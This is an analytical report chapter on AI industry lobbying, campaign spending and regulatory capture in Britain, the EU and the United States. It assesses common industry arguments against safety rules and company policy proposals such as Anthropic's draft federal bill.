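In Britain and the EU, most people who meet ministers and senior officials about AI policy come from business, and many work for global companies. In the United States, AI executives and companies also fund election campaigns, though in 2026 the groups that wanted stricter AI rules outspent those that wanted lighter ones.

### Ministers' meetings in Britain

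British departments have to publish ministers' official meetings with outside organisations. Democracy for Sale's *“Shocking” scale of Big Tech’s influence over Labour* counted 90 ministerial meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft from July to December 2024, Labour's first six months in office. Senior officials met the same companies another 47 times. Two trade bodies, techUK and the Startup Coalition, had a combined 24 meetings with ministers.

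Ministers therefore met the five American giants nearly four times as often as the two bodies that might speak for British firms. Even that ratio overstates these bodies' value as a measure of domestic access, because techUK's members include Google, Microsoft and Amazon. But the count excludes start-ups that met ministers on their own, so it doesn't show domestic firms' true share. In City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close to Big Tech*, Tim Flagg, who runs the British AI trade body UKAI, complained that "our voice is not being heard". The figures give him some support, though a trade body would probably make that complaint regardless.

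Lobbying on AI has grown very quickly. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) found 42 AI-related contacts in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025, using official records of contacts with British ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament. Some of the rise was bound to happen after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and officials may now label meetings "AI" that they would once have labelled "software".

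Scottish records also describe what each lobbyist wanted. Lobbyists promoted wider use of AI or more infrastructure for it in 63% of the 103 AI-related meetings there since 2022, and discussed the risks in 9%.

The gap is widest on data centres. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) found that 84% of ministers' meetings on the subject between July 2024 and June 2026 were with companies or their trade associations. The group sent 40 freedom-of-information requests to 18 government agencies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026). Ministers and the most senior officials had met 137 businesses, two community groups and no environmental organisations. Ministers met both community groups only after choosing their areas for new data centres. (Transparency International UK quotes a figure of 79% from the same investigation,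 but that is a share of organisations, not meetings.)

A policy of building data centres will involve many meetings with the companies that build them. Spotlight on Corruption is also not neutral, since it wants a moratorium on new data centres. Still, meeting no environmental groups is hard to defend. The finding concerns planning, water and power, and the ratio may be quite different for meetings about testing models. But the Guardian found a similar imbalance in January 2026, when it compared two years of ministers' meetings with technology companies to their meetings with campaigners on child safety and copyright.

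### Contacts that British records miss

British ministers don't have to declare WhatsApp messages, emails or impromptu phone calls with lobbyists, and special advisers don't have to declare their contacts with lobbyists at all. In May 2026 the Guardian reported that Varun Chandra, the prime minister's business adviser, had held 16 undisclosed meetings with large American technology companies. Britain's register of lobbyists covers only those who work for paying clients, so a company's own staff don't appear on it. Transparency International UK found that at most 4% of the organisations in departments' meeting records were on the register.

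Meetings that ministers describe as party-political are exempt too. *Government deletes record of Tony Blair meeting after Democracy for Sale questions* (Corderoy and Geoghegan, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Justice removed a June 2025 meeting between Blair and Shabana Mahmood, then the justice secretary, from its public register. The ministry said it had declared the meeting by mistake and held no record of the discussion. A month after the meeting, the ministry quoted Blair's think tank in a press release about using AI to prevent violence in prisons.

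The Tony Blair Institute has received hundreds of millions of pounds from Larry Ellison, co-founder of the American software company Oracle. News Sniffer's *Labour’s open door to big tech leaves critics crying foul* quotes an unnamed source who called the institute's access to Downing Street "phenomenal". The institute says its policy work is intellectually independent, and there is no evidence that Blair raised AI with Mahmood. But a count of government meetings with technology companies would leave out meetings with the institute, even though it depends on a technology billionaire's money.

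It would also miss people who already know the minister. AI companies hired 38 ministers and senior civil servants, according to Spotlight on Corruption, and they may be able to talk to former colleagues without arranging a formal meeting. Frontier developers also have access through AISI, whose staff work with them on tests. Most of that contact takes place below the level of seniority at which departments publish meetings. Governments should want some of it, because AISI can't test a model without talking to the company that made it.

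### Lobbying in Brussels

Most of the European Commission's meetings on digital policy have also been with business. Transparency International EU's *Deep pockets open doors* (2024), which uses records that begin in 2014, reports that business's share fell from 84% to 75%. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society, and one with academics.

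Spending figures give a better idea of where the lobbying companies come from. Technology companies spend €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Large American companies account for much of it, and Meta alone spends more than €10 million. These figures are the companies' own rough estimates, declared in the EU's transparency register. When Transparency International EU added up the declarations of almost 13,000 organisations across all industries, the total was between €1.6 billion and €2.4 billion.

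The register probably understates how much access European firms have. A French developer can lobby the French government, which then takes its position to Brussels, and the Commission's records don't include those conversations. Mistral's 2023 campaign against the foundation-model rules worked largely this way, through a former minister and a sympathetic president.

Researchers have also looked for signs of lobbying in the text of the Digital Omnibus, the package that delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compared the Commission's proposals with what technology companies had asked for. Seven of the eight major changes it examined closely matched the companies' positions, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). Corporate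 Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also found that Google, Microsoft and Meta had met far-right members of the European Parliament more often before the proposal, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*.

The companies got much of what they wanted, but the overlap doesn't show that their requests caused the changes. The technical standards were in fact late, and European manufacturers also wanted a delay. Several of the eight changes concern privacy law, not AI safety. A fairer comparison would also count failed requests, such as the pause for general-purpose models that European chief executives had demanded.

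Many groups opposed the Omnibus, but they were in a weaker position to influence it. Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* says that more than 130 civil society organisations and trade unions warned against reopening the laws. Unions otherwise hardly appear in the European figures.

### How the EU drafted its code of practice

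In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had privileged access to the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The drafting began in September 2024, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Independent experts, many of them academics, chaired the working groups. The developers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on large online meetings and written comments.

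The arrangement was partly justified, because developers know how they test their models and a code that none of them could follow would have been useless. But it favoured developers over everyone else, including most domestic firms. A European start-up building on a rented model had to make its case as part of the larger group.

The effect of this access is hard to determine. An early draft included large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. The final list has four compulsory items: loss of control; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The two campaign groups blamed pressure from companies for weakening the protection of fundamental rights. They may be right, but many AI safety researchers would have chosen the same four, and the AI Act has separate rules on discrimination in areas such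 as hiring. The code also kept a qualified duty to bring in outside evaluators, even though developers had good reason to resist it.

### Lobbying in Washington

The large domestic firms in the United States are also the global ones, so their lobbying budgets largely reflect spending by frontier developers and their suppliers. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Nvidia raised its spending from $640,000 to $4.9 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. These totals cover lobbying on all subjects, and much of Meta's probably went to issues such as privacy and children's safety.

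Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted 3,410 people lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 1,552 the year before. Most worked for companies or business groups. The count gives equal weight to a lobbyist who spent the whole year on AI and one who mentioned it in a single filing.

Some policy changes came soon after lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) reports that Bruce Mehlman, whose firm is one of Washington's leading AI lobbyists, joined technology executives at a White House meeting on 10 December 2025, where participants pressed for more exports of AI chips. The next day President Trump signed his order against state AI laws, which Meta and OpenAI had both opposed. The timing suggests that lobbying may have influenced the order, but Trump's administration had already disliked state AI laws for months.

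Spending figures also leave out the most valuable kind of access, which is executives' direct contact with political leaders. Under American law, people generally don't have to register as lobbyists if they spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a client, so a chief executive's dinner with the president usually doesn't appear in lobbying filings.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

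Super PACs are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that those focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress in the 2026 cycle. Britain has nothing similar, because its law caps each outside group's spending on an election at less than £1 million.

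The $79 million figure comes from a tracker run by Citation Needed, which counts spending in federal races by super PACs on both sides of the argument over regulation. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a different tracker, with a total of $72.3 million, and divides the spending by side. Groups that wanted stronger rules spent $44.4 million, and groups that wanted lighter ones spent $27.9 million.

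| Group | Main funders | Aim | General-election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, $25 million | Light regulation and pre-emption of state laws | Lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won mainly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to a linked non-profit; its chief executive and researchers | Stronger safeguards | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
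| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI industry money a liability | All 11 targets lost |

The third group's record is less impressive than it looks. The 11 targets were only ten people, because both organisations opposed the same Ohio senator. Nearly all were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won more than 40 House seats from Republicans.

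The two larger networks spent most of their money on primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they had spent $50.7 million on these races by late October, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a co-author of New York's law on frontier AI safety, was running for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI regulation (Fortune, 2026).

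Win rates are weak evidence of influence, because a group can get a high one by backing candidates who were already going to win. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to an article on the website of Representative Ted Lieu's office. The group even spent $200,000 on a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

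The effect of AI on the vote is unclear. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Hashim (2026) thinks, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, that AI decided few votes outside some local contests. Both could be true, since many people angry about data centres may already have been voting Democratic.

Unspent money can also influence politicians. Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. A politician who fears being targeted as Bores was may stay quiet about AI, and spending records would not show that influence.

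Federal trackers also leave out state elections. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes money from both sides going into these races. By early 2026, Meta had committed about $65 million to campaign groups that support state politicians friendly to the AI industry. That is not far below the federal total, and state legislatures have passed most of America's binding AI rules.

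### Who pays for safety advocacy

Advocates of safety regulation also have rich backers. Safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on US elections by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy with close ties to AI executives, especially at Anthropic, has funded many safety groups for years.

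Some of this funding buys access that doesn't appear in lobbying data. In 2023 Politico reported that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. A congressional office benefits from having a technical adviser, but the adviser's funder has views about what the office should do.

Anthropic's money needs the same scrutiny as Meta's, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in which duties Congress imposes and on whom. Sledge reports that the company barred Public First's non-profit from spending Anthropic's donations on elections. But a non-profit whose other costs are covered can spend more of its remaining money on campaigns.

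Employees have been a check on at least one company. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI employees revolted. The donation would have about doubled the money the group had left after the election.

### From access to influence

A count of meetings gives a sales pitch the same weight as a meeting where a minister summons a company to complain about its chatbot. Officials also need facts that only companies have, such as exactly how long a safety test would delay a frontier developer's next model. But a regulator that relies on companies for expertise will struggle to challenge them. *Regulatory capacity capture* (Neudert, 2023) examines that dependence in Britain's regulation of online platforms.

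Clients pay lobbyists for connections as well as expertise. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, found that Washington lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator saw their revenue fall by about 24% when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection.

Political donations can also help people get meetings with officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. All of these members were political donors, but the group told only a randomly chosen subset of the offices. Senior figures in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices.

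It is harder to establish whether access changes policy. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Yackee and Yackee, compared more than 30 American federal rules with almost 1,700 public comments on the drafts. Agencies tended to move the final rules towards what businesses wanted, but not towards what other groups wanted. This may be partly because businesses sent better evidence, but the comparison is still much closer to a measure of influence than any count of meetings. For AI rules, most of the evidence so far is that the text resembles what lobbyists proposed, or that it changed soon after they lobbied.

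*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) is more reassuring. It followed 98 policy disputes in Washington and found that the side with more money was only slightly more likely to win, partly because most attempts to change policy fail, whoever pays for them. That is less reassuring for safety regulation in a country without an AI law, because companies that want no new duties get what they want whenever policy stays the same. Britain shelved its AI safety bill, and the meeting records don't show whether lobbyists achieved that or ministers had other priorities.

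## Lobbying arguments that invoke domestic firms

Companies that oppose a safety rule tend to argue that it would put start-ups out of business, let China win or make the country irrelevant, and they seldom mention their own profits. Global companies make these arguments as readily as domestic companies do. Each argument is true of some rules, so officials need to know whether it is true of the rule they are considering and who would gain if they acted on it.

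### Two kinds of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) challenged the idea that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes Stigler's best-known conclusion, that regulation is "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The economist Mancur Olson had already explained why the public loses such contests. A rule may be worth millions to each company but only pennies to each voter, so only the companies organise.

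Stigler expected industries to use regulation largely to keep competitors out. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, which tended to be stricter where trucks competed most directly with railways. A large AI developer could similarly ask governments to require licences or audits that newcomers can't afford.

Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls "corrosive capture". Its usual signs in AI are delays, exemptions and vague duties.

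Critics have faulted OpenAI's Sam Altman both for supporting regulation and for opposing it. In May 2023 he suggested to senators that a new agency should license the most capable models, which some saw as an attempt to shut out competitors. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

Carpenter sets a demanding standard of proof for capture. An accuser has to say what the public interest required, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry's actions plausibly caused the shift. Showing that a policy's text resembles what a company wanted meets only part of this standard.

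Some evidence can help to tell the two kinds apart:

- **Who would pay.** A fixed cost with no size threshold favours large companies. A duty that starts at $500 million in revenue does not protect them from start-ups.
- **What the company already does.** Asking for a duty that it already meets costs a company nothing and may burden its competitors.
- **How it responds to an exemption for small firms.** A company trying to keep newcomers out should oppose the exemption, while one trying to weaken the rule will probably ask for the exemption to cover itself too.
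- **What it asks for in private.** SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, by a Dutch non-profit that investigates multinational companies, describes a leaked Google memo on EU platform rules. Google planned to "reset the political narrative" with help from academics and think tanks.

None of these would prove that a company is insincere, because a rule can suit a company and still be a good rule.

Dickinson draws a different lesson from Stigler. He argues that because big technology companies will shape any law written for AI, governments should mostly rely on general law, such as liability for harm, and let courts adapt it. This would avoid some capture. But courts usually act after someone has been hurt, which is too late for a biological attack or for open weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Large companies can also afford better lawyers than start-ups can.

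### How often the arguments appear

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to count signs of capture in 100 news articles. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms to look for, from lobbying and hiring former officials to enlisting small firms against a policy. Of the articles, 25 came from the researchers' own collection and 75 were Reuters articles published around the final talks on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

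Two people labelled each article separately and then resolved their disagreements. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and 49 articles contained an argument used to justify them. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 and appeals to competitiveness in 12. Appeals to the national interest, including warnings about falling behind in a race, ranked third.

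The totals depend heavily on judgement. Before discussion, the two labellers chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and none of the same ones for 35. The choice of articles mattered too, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Birhane and colleagues also count it as a mechanism when a government repeats an industry's position and plays down others, even if the position is right. They do not claim that any mechanism changed a law. Their list is better suited to finding weakened rules than rules that keep newcomers out.

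### "Rules will kill start-ups"

The most persuasive version of this argument is that founders who expect high legal costs may not start companies, a loss that surveys of existing firms would miss. The fall in new apps after the GDPR is some evidence for this.

The heads of large companies make the argument too. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling senators in 2023 that a new law should not stop innovation by "smaller companies, open source models" and small-scale researchers. This concern is compatible with strict duties on OpenAI, and Altman was proposing some at the time. But other companies cite the same concern to oppose rules for everyone.

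The argument that a rule harms domestic start-ups justifies weakening it only if the rule applies to them, the cost is high relative to their revenue, and a threshold, a simpler procedure or public money for testing could not solve the problem. The EU's high-risk duties apply to start-ups and are sometimes expensive relative to their revenue, but a simpler procedure for small firms removes much of that cost. Very few start-ups train models large enough for frontier safety duties to apply, so the argument does not justify weakening those duties.

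It also matters who is speaking for the start-ups. SOMO based its study on interviews with campaigners who had followed the EU's technology laws, together with published records. It describes several groups that claim to represent small companies but take money from large ones:

- Allied for Startups receives funding from Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft.
- ACT, which welcomed the Digital Omnibus, relies mainly on Apple.
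- The Connected Commerce Council sent voting recommendations to members of the European Parliament on behalf of a list of small firms. When journalists contacted the firms, most did not remember signing. A lobbying company ran the group, and Google paid for its EU work.

Allied for Startups and ACT told SOMO that their sponsors do not decide their positions, and the Connected Commerce Council said it discloses its partnership with Google. The evidence about funding is much stronger than the evidence that funding changed what the groups said. A small shop that advertises through Google may well want the same advertising rules as Google. Officials can learn more by asking a group how many members it consulted and then speaking to some of them.

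Cost estimates need similar checks. Before the EU had even published its proposals for platform regulation, a Google-funded report predicted that they would cost 2 million jobs and €85 billion in GDP. For the AI Act, the Center for Data Innovation, which technology companies help to fund, predicted a cost of €31 billion over five years and a fall of almost 20% in AI investment. That is hard to square with the Commission's own estimate of 17%, which covered only high-risk systems. If those were 5–15% of AI spending, the average extra cost across all AI would be:

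17% × 5% to 15% ≈ 0.9% to 2.6%

Investment could still fall by more than that if investors feared uncertainty as well as cost, but anyone predicting a 20% fall would need evidence of that fear.

### "A rival country will win"

People who use this argument usually mean that China will overtake the United States. The most serious version is that the country with the best AI gains a large military and economic advantage, so if safety rules slow down the more responsible country, the advantage goes to one that cares less about safety and the rules make the world more dangerous.

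American companies and politicians of both parties have invoked domestic firms in arguments about AI regulation. Leach studied about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. She sorted passages by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies' success serves American values. At one hearing, a senior Nvidia scientist asked senators to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead".

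Leach writes in one place that ten of sixteen witnesses represented industry, but elsewhere she counts 21 witnesses, so industry's share was between 48% and 63%. She coded the testimony alone, and no second reader checked her themes. Her transcripts show senators repeating industry's language, though some of them probably held these views before the hearings. Critics such as Stuart Russell also testified to AI's enormous potential, so senators' belief in that potential is weak evidence of capture.

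*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) accepts that AI matters for national security and asks whether removing safeguards would help. It identifies three assumptions behind the argument for removing them.

The first is that a lead will last. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. More recently, Raschka put China's best open-weight model about three months behind. A country that gives up a safety law for a lead of a few weeks might therefore soon lose that lead and no longer have the law.

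But a short lead also supports the opposing argument, because if China is three months behind, a three-month American pause could erase the lead. Abiri's figures are a good reason not to give up permanent rules for a temporary gain in speed, but they are not evidence that long delays would be safe.

The second assumption is that safety rules slow developers down substantially. A 30-day test before release would delay a public product by 30 days, about a third of a three-month lead. The developer could still use the model internally and train the next one, so its research lead might hardly change. The delay could even slow followers who train their models on the leader's published outputs. Chinese companies have come this close despite needing approval before launch.

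Abiri makes the stronger claim that regulation often speeds up innovation, citing environmental standards and the rise of Tesla and BYD. Both companies also benefited from large subsidies and cheaper batteries, so the example shows little about the effect of standards alone. He also cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That modest claim is easier to defend and is enough to answer the lobbying argument.

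The third assumption is that extra speed does more for national security than safeguards do. Whether this is true depends on the safeguard. Protecting model weights from theft is a safety duty that also preserves a lead, because a rival that steals the weights catches up almost immediately. Abiri also warns that models released without adequate checks can give adversaries tools for cyber attacks and biological weapons. A long approval process for harmless models would be harder to defend on national security grounds.

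The race argument often supports policies other than deregulation. In a submission to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) reported that China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. If electricity is the main constraint, the government should speed up power stations and grid connections rather than drop safety tests, which do not affect the power supply.

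The argument is even weaker outside the two leading countries. Britain has no frontier lead to lose, and a British exemption would hardly affect whether America or China wins.

### "Regulation means irrelevance"

On this view, a country that only regulates will end up with little worth regulating. It will lose tax revenue and skilled people, and its officials will have to rely on foreign companies to understand the technology. Eventually other countries will write the standards, and its own rules will stop mattering. Reynolds's complaint about rules with nobody to regulate is one version of this argument. Bertuzzi (2026) reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warned in April 2026 that Europe could become a "vassal state". However, he was asking for public contracts, not the repeal of safety rules.

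SOMO traces how this argument spread through EU policy. In 2018 the Commission set up an expert group on AI, and 37 of its 56 members represented the technology industry. After ChatGPT appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft met European leaders, and according to one campaigner, the conversation moved from safety to fear of falling behind. The final AI Act made the duties binding, so SOMO is wrong to say that the self-regulation proposed by France, Germany and Italy prevailed. The lobbying did help to win concessions, but it was less successful than SOMO suggests.

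The argument holds only if regulation is a main reason domestic firms are weak. In the plan it published in April, Mistral AI gives more weight to other causes. It says that Europe accounts for 5% of the world's venture capital funds, compared with 52% for the United States and about 40% for China. European insurers and pension funds put less than 1% of their assets into AI and other advanced technology, compared with 5–10% in America. Companies also have to deal with 27 national legal systems when they expand, and repealing the AI Act would not fix any of these problems.

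Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, questions whether Europe needs its own frontier AI companies. It argues that the rules a developer follows matter more than where it comes from, and that Europe can gain more by adopting AI than by developing it. This is a good answer to the claim that only countries with leading AI companies can influence AI, but Bruegel underrates the risk of losing access to foreign models. In June, Anthropic could have complied with European law and still been unable to supply Fable 5.

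### What companies asked for in 2026

Mistral AI's plan contains 22 measures, most of which concern talent, capital and customers. They include a work permit for AI specialists within 15 working days and a preference for European suppliers in public contracts. To qualify for the preference, a company would need its seat, substantial operations and decisive control in the EU. Mistral would presumably qualify despite its American and Korean shareholders, while a European subsidiary of Google would not.

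Mistral asks the EU to remove overlaps between laws, create a single place to report incidents and let developers of general-purpose models use regulatory sandboxes. These changes could cut costs without removing any safety duty. Mistral also asks that new rules not apply until the standards and guidelines for them are ready. This request is more worrying, because companies help to write the standards and could postpone the law by working slowly. A fixed final date for the rules to take effect would limit the delay.

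Mistral also wants any AI provider with more than €500 million in annual revenue to have to publish verified reports on the environmental impact of its systems before it can win public contracts. The duty may be justified, but the threshold means that it would fall mainly on large American companies, so a domestic challenger can use such a rule to raise its competitors' costs.

OpenAI published "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" the same month. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists its proposals, including a public wealth fund, faster expansion of the electricity grid, incident reporting and wide access to AI. It also suggests preparing for a future in which "a narrow set" of highly capable models need audits before and after release. The company had received more than 400 responses by June, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

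Critics suspected both kinds of capture. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* asks whether the audits would create a barrier that only rich incumbents could cross. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) contrasts the proposals with OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047. The first worry is less convincing, since audits limited to the most capable models would spare nearly all start-ups. The second is more serious, because a company commits itself to very little by supporting future audits in general terms if it opposes the laws that would require them.

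OpenAI later offered a more detailed blueprint for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the blueprint's main requirements, such as severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on earlier steps that it does not state. Without those steps, an audit requirement could exist for years before anyone could carry out an audit.

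Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes its terms. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. A federal judge would have the power to halt a model, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

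California's SB 53 uses almost the same numbers to define the risks that a developer must assess. Anthropic's draft uses them as the minimum for stopping a release, which is a much weaker use. The word "imminent" is also a problem, because a judge could reasonably decide that a model that might help someone build a weapon over a year posed no imminent risk on the day of its release.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The June order against Fable 5 gives some support to this argument, because the government acted without first proving its case to a judge. The order also gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want a court involved. But court involvement has a good public-interest justification too, because a government with unchecked power over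 releases could use it to punish companies it dislikes.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's published ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, responds that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it, and that a weak draft gives negotiators a low starting point. Anthropic has since called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

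The draft looks more like an attempt to limit regulation than to keep newcomers out. But Anthropic has also funded a non-profit that supports stronger safeguards, and a federal duty to undergo evaluation would go beyond current federal law. Whether the bill would weaken safety rules overall depends largely on which state laws it would replace.

### The status of US pre-emption

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law overriding state AI rules. The House approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

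The next serious attempt came on 4 June 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI.

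In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. The bill would set national standards for audits, incident reporting and assessing catastrophic risks, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hashim considers the bill much stronger than Anthropic's draft.

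Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to remain in place after the election but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Supporters of pre-emption often say that start-ups cannot follow 50 sets of rules. That concern is reasonable for laws on hiring or consumer protection, which apply to many small companies, but it is a poor reason to override state laws on frontier models, which bind only a few large developers with plenty of lawyers. Congress could also set a national minimum and let states go beyond it. Rules would be less uniform than under full pre-emption, but a weak federal law could not cancel a stronger state one.

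### Where domestic and global firms disagree

Nearly all AI companies want cheaper electricity, faster visas and less duplicated paperwork. Governments can often grant these requests without changing safety duties. Domestic and global companies have different interests on several other questions.

| Policy | Would-be frontier developers | Start-ups using others' models | Global frontier developers |
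|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for domestic suppliers | Gain | Gain, unless the underlying model must be domestic too | Lose |
| Competition rules for cloud services | Mostly gain | Gain | Cloud owners lose, their customers may gain |
| Subsidised compute | Gain | Gain if they train or adapt models | Need it little, but may compete for electricity |
| Testing duties on frontier models | Pay once they pass the threshold | Gain better-tested models | Pay, and can afford to |

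The purchasing row shows why Mistral's alliance with other domestic firms may not last. A French start-up that builds software on Claude would gain if contracts favoured French companies, but lose if they also required a European model. A founder may also want competition rules that are strict on a cloud provider's pricing but loose on mergers, so that the same provider can buy the company later.

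After an inquiry into large language models, the UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned in 2024 that officials could come to rely on a narrow group of company experts. It recommended making competition an explicit aim of AI policy.

If a global company says that a safety rule would hurt domestic start-ups, a minister can ask whether it also supports cheaper cloud contracts and easier switching between suppliers, which would help start-ups at the global company's expense. If the company says no, its warning about the safety rule could still be true, but the minister would have good reason to get the evidence from start-ups instead.

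## Separating promotion from regulation and widening consultation

A department that promotes, funds or partly owns an industry has a reason to be lenient if it also enforces the industry's safety rules. Even honest officials may inspect less often or settle for a warning.

American banking offers an unusually good measure of this kind of leniency because federal and state supervisors take turns examining many of the same banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare their grades. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors had fewer resources and seemed to worry more about the local economy. The study found no support for the theory that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

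### Three American precedents

In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both developing civil nuclear power and regulating its safety. By the early 1970s, critics accused the commission of suppressing its own engineers' doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

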